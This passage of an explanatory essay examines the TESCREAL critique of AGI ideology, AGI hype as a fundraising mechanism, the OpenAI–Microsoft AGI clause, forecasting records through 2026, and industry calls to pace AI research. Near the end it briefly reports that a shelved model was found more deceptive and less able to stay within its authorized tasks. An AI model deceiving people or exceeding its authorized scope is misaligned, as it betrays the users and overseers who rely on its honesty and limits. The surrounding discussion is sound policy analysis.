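Torres also told Hendrix that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That is a much stronger claim than saying they influenced the pursuit of AGI, and the history of AI counts against it. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, which gave the field its name, already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. In 1965, more than two decades before extropianism, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the same year.

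In 2026 Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He also said that few scholars had engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack people who disagree. Torres replied that the framework is still fairly new and that more and more people use it. Torres also thought there was good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist. These replies don't address Lazar's point about history, since the framework's growing use doesn't show that its history is complete.

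Torres could better answer that the movements kept the ambition to build humanlike machines alive when it was embarrassing. AI researchers had wanted such machines since the 1950s, but they had failed so often that by the 2000s most of them avoided saying so. Torres remembers that it was a struggle to get prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. On this account, Goertzel, Legg and Yudkowsky did not invent the goal, but they may have brought it back years before anyone else would have.

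Gebru has described what happened next as a merger. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's systems depend on, came mostly from people outside the movements, such as Hinton and Bengio. DeepMind and OpenAI brought these researchers together with people who wanted AGI. This account is more convincing than the idea that one ideology produced the whole race, because the technology has its own history. Once neural networks could write essays and computer programs, many people with no interest in Extropianism might have started talking about general intelligence.

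The two accounts differ on why researchers later changed their minds. Gebru says that Bengio became convinced of the danger after talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Bengio himself has said that ChatGPT changed his view of how soon human-level AI might come. Both could be true, but to debunk Bengio's opinion, a critic would have to show that the conversations would have convinced him even if the technology had not advanced.

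AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* offers a rival explanation that relies less on philosophy. Companies like OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. Both accounts could be true if the founders believed in AGI and their companies then found that the idea sold well. But AI Now's account, unlike the ideological one, implies that OpenAI would probably keep promising AGI for as long as the promise appealed to investors, even if everyone at the company stopped believing in a posthuman future.

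*TESCREAL*, Torres's entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, still presents the framework as a way to study the root causes of the race to build AGI. Torres now traces the movement to Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics, and dates its enormous influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015. According to Torres, the movement holds that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as fast as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. That fairly describes some laboratory founders, but it can't be the creed of a movement that includes Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely.

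### Accelerationists and AI safety advocates

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a suspect who had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His family said he had a history of mental illness. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, as did Yudkowsky. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Andreessen and the safety advocates do not think they are on the same side, but Torres sees their quarrel as a family dispute between people "who share most everything else".

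Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is supposedly part of the same family but has no letter in the acronym. It was gaining followers in 2023 as Gebru and Torres were introducing the term, and Torres joked at the Truthdig event that the acronym might have to become even clunkier to include it. The movement's name mocks effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and one of its main promoters, says that the real existential threat is failing to accelerate. On an early website, e/acc supporters disclaimed any affinity for biological humans and promised to "preserve the light of technocapital".

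Torres argues that effective altruists and accelerationists differ mainly about timing and odds. Accelerationists think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone and want it now, while many effective altruists think society isn't ready for it. Both hope that people will eventually colonize space and build a vast civilization there. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Torres calls their visions of the future "more or less identical". In the LessWrong post *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. One character will accept any superintelligence that spreads consciousness through the cosmos, while another insists that it must also carry human values. A listener who had never thought about spreading anything through the cosmos would mainly notice how much the two agree on.

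Ozy Brennan, a writer in the Rationalist and effective altruist communities, partly accepts this. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats as a medieval peasant might see them. The peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and equality before the law, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to make sense of their arguments. "TESCREAL" can similarly help an outsider follow a debate in which everyone assumes that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future.

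Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Someone can accept the evidence for malaria nets and never think about digital minds. At the Truthdig event, Gebru similarly conceded that the later movements in the acronym, unlike the earlier ones, do not have to be transhumanist. She thought they all shared a utilitarian wish to maximize something. But Torres added that people can be transhumanists, effective altruists or even longtermists without being utilitarians, which leaves no doctrine that all seven movements require.

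The seven movements might still have a family resemblance, with each sharing something with some of the others. That would justify a common name, but not attributing Bostrom's views to someone who works on malaria. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the seven as "distinct but overlapping communities", a modest claim that is easy to defend.

Brennan's position has shifted since the essay, which claimed that Andreessen shares Yudkowsky's assumption that the future will get very strange very quickly. In 2026 Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or enclose the sun in machinery for immortal people to live on. If that is right, Andreessen and these advocates disagree about the premises too. Andreessen's manifesto supports the later reading, since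 the endless growth he envisions doesn't require anyone to stop being human. Yet Brennan also compared the dispute to Lutherans hating nothing so much as a different kind of Lutheran, and said that many Rationalists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar in other ways.

The comparison seems to support Torres's argument only up to a point. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants shared most of their beliefs, and a historian may reasonably call them all Christians, but their shared Christianity doesn't explain why one prince supported the pope and another threw out his bishops. Similarly, if the TESCREAL bundle includes both people racing to build AGI and people who want an international treaty to prevent it, belonging to the bundle doesn't explain why anyone is racing. The explanation has to be ambition, money or a lower estimate of the danger.

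### Is it a religion?

Gebru and Torres both call the bundle a secular religion. Torres points to its promises of immortality, a paradise without suffering, and resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Torres also compares the singularity to the Rapture, and visions of AI killing everyone to the last judgment. Torres, who grew up evangelical, says that transhumanism once filled "a religion-shaped hole" in their life. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, also finds the movement religious and considers it more influential than most of the world's religions.

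Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan supports religion. This answers the suggestion that hope is suspicious, but not the possibility that believers protect their hopes from evidence, which would be the damaging similarity to religion. For example, a promise of resurrection after freezing is hard to test in one lifetime, and someone who badly wants it to be true may not look hard for reasons to doubt it.

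Yudkowsky changed his mind about the central event of the supposed faith. He began as an enthusiast for the singularity, which he once predicted for 2025, and came to think that it would probably kill everyone. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. People there seem able to disagree, though mostly about what superintelligence will do and less about whether it is coming.

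Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studied the AI safety community for the same issue of First Monday, told Hendrix that she kept meeting people wearing things like effective altruist T-shirts who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Professors took grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation without asking what it stood for. Such people strengthen an institution by taking part, but they are a good reason not to infer a person's beliefs from the conferences they attend.

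### Conspiracy, contradiction and Cosmism

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym from the left in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes is a sociologist and transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He and Sennesh accuse Gebru and Torres of linking quite different philosophies, as conspiracy theorists would, to make them look like the project of a Silicon Valley elite. They argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics leave out, and that some of the tenets are incompatible. They share some of the criticisms, especially of the billionaires, but fear that the acronym will discourage the left from thinking about the future at all. Both discussed its faults again on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

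The term "conspiracy theory" doesn't fit most of what Gebru and Torres do, because conspiracy theorists usually allege secret coordination, whereas Bostrom's affiliations, the Singularity Summit and the investments in Anthropic are all public. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case about the tenets, because people in these movements have held positions that are hard to reconcile. Extropians wanted markets and individuals to steer the future with little interference from governments, while Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down AI research by treaty and to enforce the treaty with military strikes if necessary.

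In answer to the point about progressives, Torres told Hendrix that left-wing transhumanists exist but have contributed little to the TESCREAL movement itself, and that a more libertarian strain influenced the AGI race. This is plausible, but it makes the claim much narrower, because the "T" then stands only for transhumanists who influenced the pursuit of AGI. Gebru and Torres would be describing a network of people chosen partly because they helped to build AI companies, so the finding that the network helped to build those companies would follow partly from how its members were chosen.

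Cosmism is the movement that fits worst. Brennan treats it as a near-synonym for Extropianism. Goertzel's manifesto appeared in the year DeepMind opened, too late to have inspired it, and there is little evidence that the Russian Cosmists influenced American transhumanists in the 1990s. The Russians worked in an Orthodox Christian setting and seem to have reached similar hopes separately. Gebru has said that she didn't know what Cosmism was until she began reading about the first AGI book. Goertzel did a great deal to promote the term AGI, and his Cosmism explains why he wanted AGI. But this shows only that Cosmism mattered to one important man, and it's doubtful that so small a movement deserves its own letter in the acronym.

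### From Galton to transhumanism

The British scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that ability runs in families and that careful marriages could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. *Positive* eugenics encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and *negative* eugenics tried to stop others from having any. California forcibly sterilized about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's program as a model.

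Gebru and Torres call all this first-wave eugenics, which worked on whole populations and needed many generations. What they call second-wave eugenics came with genetic engineering and other technologies that might change people within one generation. Defenders of such changes usually want individuals or parents to choose them, a position philosophers have called "liberal eugenics". Nicholas Agar defended it in a 2004 book of that name, on the condition that the state does not decide which children are best. Torres considers transhumanism a form of liberal eugenics and doubts that it would stay liberal. If most parents selected embryos for high test scores, the others might feel they had to do the same.

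Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist, connects the two waves. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay proposing that humanity could transcend itself as a species, and he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. According to Torres, the first-wave eugenicists who developed transhumanism asked why they should stop at perfecting human beings if they could create something superior. Huxley co-wrote a book against Nazi race theory in 1935, but he also worried that the poorest people were having too many children.

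Eugenics and early transhumanism are therefore historically linked, but it is less clear which ideas were passed on. The first Extropians came thirty years after Huxley's essay, and their use of the same word doesn't show that they adopted his views about heredity. The link also doesn't extend to every movement in the acronym. Effective altruism owes much more to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, which argued that rich people must help the distant poor, than to Huxley. Gebru herself says that effective altruists need not be transhumanists, so tracing transhumanism back to eugenics can't show that all effective altruists are heirs of eugenics.

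Even liberal eugenics and transhumanism do not imply each other. Agar later wrote a book against radical enhancement because he thought people would lose much of what they value in human life. Someone else may want to live for 200 years and have no opinion about which children should be born. Eugenics was wicked because of its coercion, its ranking of people's worth and its bad science about groups. A drug against aging would involve none of these if anyone could choose to take it. Choosing embryos for intelligence comes closer, because it encourages parents to rank possible children.

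### Did the prejudices survive?

Some of Gebru and Torres's evidence doesn't depend on the movements' ancestry. On the Extropian mailing list in 1996, prominent members ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press might call the movement neo-Nazi. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages as a student and apologized for it in January 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent ones, though he added that evolution is so slow that other developments will overtake it before this matters. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, whose writing about race and IQ many scholars regard as racist.

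More recently, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people by their expected usefulness to the long-term future. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has said that anyone with an IQ below 120 would have lost points. People working on AI could score highly, while people working on poverty or climate change did badly. Scoring people partly by IQ looks much more like Galton's project than wanting a longer life does.

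These cases justify a charge against particular people and at least one organization. But a list of bad examples can't show how common such attitudes are, so it can't establish Gebru and Torres's claim that they are "pervasive". It would help to know whether people in these movements hold such views more often than other academics and engineers do. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres grants that they and Gebru introduced the term for people they see as "deeply problematic" and dangerous. Anyone who uses it as a neutral label should know that Gebru and Torres meant it as an accusation. A commenter complained that the post had plenty of sources for the cosmic visions and none for the charge of racism, though Torres had given sources elsewhere.

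The argument must then show that prejudiced people produce harmful machines, and Gebru's best-known research suggests that the connection is not so direct. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those systems had one defined task, and unrepresentative data and careless testing were enough to explain their failures, without any hope of a posthuman future. People who want AGI may make such failures worse by using datasets too large for anyone to check, but so could a company that only wanted a better search engine.

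Other researchers have begun to build on the genealogy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to critique AI safety and argues that the humanity in these utopias does not really include Black people. That claim might be right even if Huxley had never written about transhumanism, since readers can judge it by looking at who appears in the utopias and who has a say in them.

It is also easy to use a genealogy against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of apocalypse and millennium to arguments among Christian theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this is correct, concluding that Gebru and Torres are therefore wrong about DeepMind would be the genetic fallacy. Rejecting Bostrom's arguments about the future because of their origins would be the same mistake, so critics have to answer them on their merits.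 Torres does offer such arguments elsewhere, including that the vision would end humanity.

### Asking the people who build it

Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews, and Brennan thinks that many have never heard of them. Nobody can tell from manifestos how large either group is. When RU Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, interviewed Torres for the transhumanist magazine Mindplex, he asked whether many people really accept the whole bundle and promised to poll his readers. But we could learn little from that poll about what OpenAI's engineers believe.

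An anonymous survey of staff at several laboratories would be much better. It should ask about separate beliefs, such as whether people ought to upload their minds, whether future lives count as much as present ones, and whether intelligence is mostly inherited. The survey could name the movements at the end, so that the names don't influence the answers. If the seven form a bundle, people who hold one of these beliefs should be much more likely to hold the others. Researchers could compare the answers with those of similarly skilled engineers in other fields, such as databases. They should also ask when each person came to hold a belief, because staff may pick up longtermism from colleagues after they take the job.

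Surveys would reveal less about the founders, who are few and have reasons to flatter themselves. Their old emails are better evidence of what they thought at the time, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of them public. A historian could compare how often the founders discussed utopia or extinction with how often they discussed beating Google.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, has also declared AGI to be its goal, which offers another test of Torres's account of the race. Hendrix raised the possibility of a Chinese alternative to Silicon Valley's vision but suspected that Silicon Valley had shaped it too. Torres's account will look stronger if DeepSeek's founders turn out to have read Bostrom and Yudkowsky before they chose AGI as their goal. But if they were mainly trying to keep up with OpenAI, competition may now be enough to spread the goal to people who have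 never believed in any of the seven movements.

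## Does the promise serve the companies that make it?

A company could keep promising AGI long after its staff stopped caring about a posthuman future, as long as the promise was useful to the company. Critics think the promise is very useful because it helps to raise money, makes a few executives look like the right people to decide how AI develops, and gives legislators a reason to leave them alone. But true statements can also benefit the people who make them, so a functional criticism must identify a mechanism that keeps the promise in circulation because it is useful. On Shelby's stricter definition, it must also identify a falsehood.

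### Two essays by rival executives

Barkett asks how an essay can give a company authority, and examines two texts from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett reads both as attempts to create a *sociotechnical imaginary*. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the term in 2009. Their 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity* defines it as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that depend on advances in science and technology. They first applied the term to governments, such as the United States, which promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" program, and South Korea, which made nuclear power part of becoming a developed country. Voters in a democracy can punish a government if they dislike the future it promotes, but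 they can't punish OpenAI or Anthropic in the same way. This worries Barkett more than whether the forecasts are right.

Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what writers say, how they phrase it and what they leave out. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long with hardly any hedging, while Amodei's is about ten thousand words long with constant hedging. Barkett reasons that leaders of competing companies with different attitudes to risk should want to sound different, so whatever their essays have in common probably comes from the position their companies are in. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves that the essays share.

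In *self-exemption*, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he has mostly kept quiet about AI's benefits, partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist, and that he dislikes executives who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that most diseases will be defeated. In *teleological naturalization*, a writer makes a series of decisions look like the course of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces years of disputed research and enormous investment to three words, "deep learning worked".

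A writer who uses *qualified acknowledgment* admits a problem but keeps the same forecast. Altman, for example, raises job losses and then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. *Implicit indispensability* depends mostly on omission. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentions revenue, competitors or obligations to investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Yet both describe a future that seems out of reach without companies like theirs, and both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI.

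These examples are apt, but Barkett is unfair to say that Amodei's hedges do nothing to narrow his claims. Barkett quotes him as open to the idea of "1000 years of progress in 5–10 years", but ends the quotation just before Amodei narrows his forecast by explaining why he doubts that even a hundred years of progress could fit into one year.

The two companies are also less independent than the comparison requires. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to co-found Anthropic, so he and Altman had years to pick up the same habits of speech. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. It would help to analyze a third kind of text in the same way, such as a cancer charity's appeal for donations. If the four moves also appeared there, they might only be common features of hopeful fundraising.

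The study is good evidence that executives claim authority over the future, but Barkett says its method can't show how readers respond. Someone could read both essays and trust neither author.

On a simpler, commercial reading, talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of cures soothes regulators. Barkett accepts this reading but thinks it is incomplete, because an executive who writes on behalf of humanity also helps to create the role of humanity's steward, which he then appears to fill. Disclosure rules might be enough if the promise were only advertising, but Barkett would prefer public forums in which the companies have to appear as businesses with their own interests and people discuss the development of AI as a series of choices. Barkett admits that nobody yet knows how such forums should work when even the developers are unsure what their systems will be able to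 do.

### Hype without a deadline

Most technological hype is short-lived, because investors soon find out what the product does. A company that promises a better insulin has to produce one, and will struggle to recover if it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI hype isn't tested this way. AGI has no agreed definition, use or date, so a disappointing year doesn't prove the promise false. Belsunces Gonçalves uses *deep hype* to mean promises to transform civilization so far into an undefined future that people can hardly check them now.

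Investors still need to picture what they are funding, so technologists give them scenarios, metaphors and prototypes, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls *sociotechnical fictions*. People don't recognize them as fiction because they come from engineers and scientists. These fictions attract money, which pays for computers and researchers, and the resulting systems make the next scenario easier to believe. Venture capital suits this process because a fund can afford to lose most of its investments if one company grows enormously.

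A functional criticism of the promise needs a mechanism by which the belief spreads because it is useful to those who hold it, and fundraising provides something like one. A founder who expects to build useful office software will find it harder to raise ten billion dollars than one who expects to cure all diseases. If investors keep choosing founders with the largest visions, the people running the largest AI companies will tend to be sincere believers in very large futures, without anyone having to lie. Their sincerity therefore doesn't answer the charge that the belief spreads because it attracts investment.

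Belsunces Gonçalves is less convincing about who the believers are. The paper attributes the promise of AGI to cyberlibertarians and longtermists who reject democratic regulation of markets and technology. That describes Andreessen fairly well, but many longtermists want governments to regulate AI much more strictly. Hassabis has also repeatedly moved his forecast closer, whereas deep hype might lead us to expect the date to keep receding.

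Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, thinks money explains only part of the appeal. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an ideology of technological salvation that treats every problem as technological, promises the perpetual growth that technology companies want, and offers an escape from every limit, including death. The vision he attributes to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes an "immortal future in space" with limitless energy. According to a review in Lawfare, Becker takes the visionaries seriously but considers them terribly wrong.

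Physics does rule out endless growth, even for a civilization that settles space. If energy use rose by 3% a year, in about three centuries people would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth provides, and about seven centuries later they would need the Sun's entire output. But cheaper houses and a cure for Alzheimer's disease don't require endless growth, so Becker's objection is much stronger against the posthuman future than against the other two promises.

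### What the word "AGI" was worth to Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached financial consequences to the term "AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This fitted OpenAI's mission, since a technology intended to benefit all of humanity wasn't supposed to belong to one investor.

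The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's wording from 2019 until it disappeared. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

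OpenAI could have met that test by selling advertisements, and giving away a cure for malaria would not have counted toward it. Tech Policy Press argues that most definitions of AGI suit either the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it or the mystique of a fringe ideology, and this definition was itself a financial arrangement.

Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they amounted to AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI.

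Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned this arrangement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* puts at $38 billion. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirms this. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times.

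Microsoft gave up something valuable to get rid of the clause, so it evidently thought AGI was more than a slogan. But it was worried that OpenAI might declare AGI whether or not its systems had changed the world. In the end both companies preferred fixed dates. OpenAI took AGI out of its most important contract as it prepared for a stock market listing, though it still tells the public that AGI will be a turning point for humanity.

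### The record in 2026

Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time in an essay of October 2025. He meant that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory, not that there was a plot. In his account, the belief is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promises a better future to those who uncover hidden truths, and offers salvation from the horrors of this world. This is a fair description of some believers, but whether it discredits the belief depends on the independent evidence, and there was a great deal of that over the following year.

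Some skeptics argued that the goal was out of reach in principle. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published a proof in 2023 that learning humanlike thinking from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI was not technically feasible. The 2023 proof covers any pattern of behavior a machine might have to learn, however arbitrary, so it doesn't rule out learning the patterns that people actually display. It applies even less to machines that solve people's problems by thinking quite differently from people.

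Skeptics have been most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

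Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, and argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He is therefore not a neutral judge, though he reports his own forecasting errors as well as other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

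"Almost everyone" in Todd's title goes too far. The research group Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest. The median forecast was accurate for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual score of 40.7%) but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Enthusiasts also made bad mistakes. In *2025 in AI predictions*, one of them gives a 60% chance that an OpenAI model will solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Marcus, by contrast, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had helped draw up.

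Company leaders' forecasts held up surprisingly well. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. They had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and they did exaggerate a little, but superforecasters and the public, who had no such motive, erred much more in the opposite direction. Someone who believed the executives and added a year would have done better than someone who dismissed their forecasts because they were raising money. This is a serious problem for arguments that use the companies' motives to discredit their claims about capability.

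This is not much of a problem for a promise about cures or cheap housing. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast has come true, but the prediction that it would transform the world has not so far. Todd also finds no large effects on employment or economic output, and expected none by now.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof step by step, failed attempts hurt no one, and a theorem needs neither a buyer nor regulatory approval. A new cancer drug has to go through human trials, which can take years, and then somebody has to pay for it. A cheaper house needs land and a permit. Sharing the profits of automation requires a tax, or at least owners willing to give up some of their gains. Better systems may speed up parts of this work, but a 94% score on FrontierMath is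 not evidence that a legislature will pass Altman's equity fund.

The technical success of AI systems makes the question of self-interest more pressing, because public trust and freedom from regulation are worth more to companies whose systems work. If the systems didn't work, it would hardly matter whether people trusted Altman to manage the future.

### Would a self-interested company ask for brakes?

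In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. They believed the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

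The signatories of the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Many people took this for a demand to slow down at once, and Gold (2026) reported it that way in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that asking only for the tools to be developed let people sign even if they didn't think it was time to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

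A purely cynical account of the promise doesn't predict such a letter, but the letter is weaker evidence of selflessness than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, so their employees risked little by signing, and no company had to delay anything. "We can't stop unless everyone stops" may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company in a race. The AI Now Institute goes further, claiming that people who warn loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Such warnings can help sell a product by making it sound powerful. But if critics treat both promises and warnings as advertising, nothing an executive says can be evidence against their theory, so they need to look at what companies give up.

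That September, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Missing a release costs money and lets competitors get ahead, so this decision counts for more than a signature. But few businesses would want to buy a model that deceives them, and OpenAI released a successor in November. The decision suggests that safety standards can delay a product by some weeks, but nobody knows whether a company would keep to them if that meant a delay of two years.

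Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

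David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies get a regulator to serve their interests at the public's expense, for instance by imposing rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Sacks had made much the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that places its strictest requirements only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

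Sacks is right that compliance can protect large companies. Unless the law exempts small companies, one with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay for outside testing far more easily than one with fifty employees. But the waiting period would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would mainly hold back whichever company was ahead and give the others two or three months to catch up. It is hard to see why a company that led the field, or hoped to, would propose this merely to protect its position. Still, Amodei's plan would let the companies now building AGI continue to build it. They would remain the indispensable builders that Barkett finds in the essays, though with inspectors on site. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists may earn less from start-ups that have to comply with more rules, but a financial interest doesn't prove either him or Amodei wrong.

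Altman and Amodei probably believe most of what they write, and events have borne out a good deal of it, but the belief has also been extremely good for their companies. They are in a similar position to a surgeon who earns a good living from an operation she recommends. She may be sincere, and right that it often works, but it is still sensible to ask for a second opinion from someone who won't profit from it. Anyone with the right software can check OpenAI's proofs without trusting Altman, but there is no comparable way to check his assurance that everyone will share in the proceeds. His company's interests are also most likely to differ from the public's on that subject.

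## Could AGI make goods abundant, and who would receive them?

Economists have a fairly simple reason to take the promise of abundance seriously. An economy produces things with labor and capital, which here means machines, buildings and anything else productive that isn't a person. Companies can build more machines but not more workers. Each worker can use only so many machines, so each extra machine adds less than the last, and long-run growth depends on inventions that let each worker do more. In the United States, such inventions have raised average income by about 2% a year since 1870.

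### When machines can build machines

If AI and robots could do every job, including research, the number of workers would no longer limit output. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the simplest case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. Because machines can make machines, A is also the number of new machines each one could build in a year. With A fixed, output grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If research also raises A, growth accelerates, and the number of robots might double one year and triple the next. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. They are less sure about automating research alone, because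 millions of AI researchers may not be able to work usefully at the same time.

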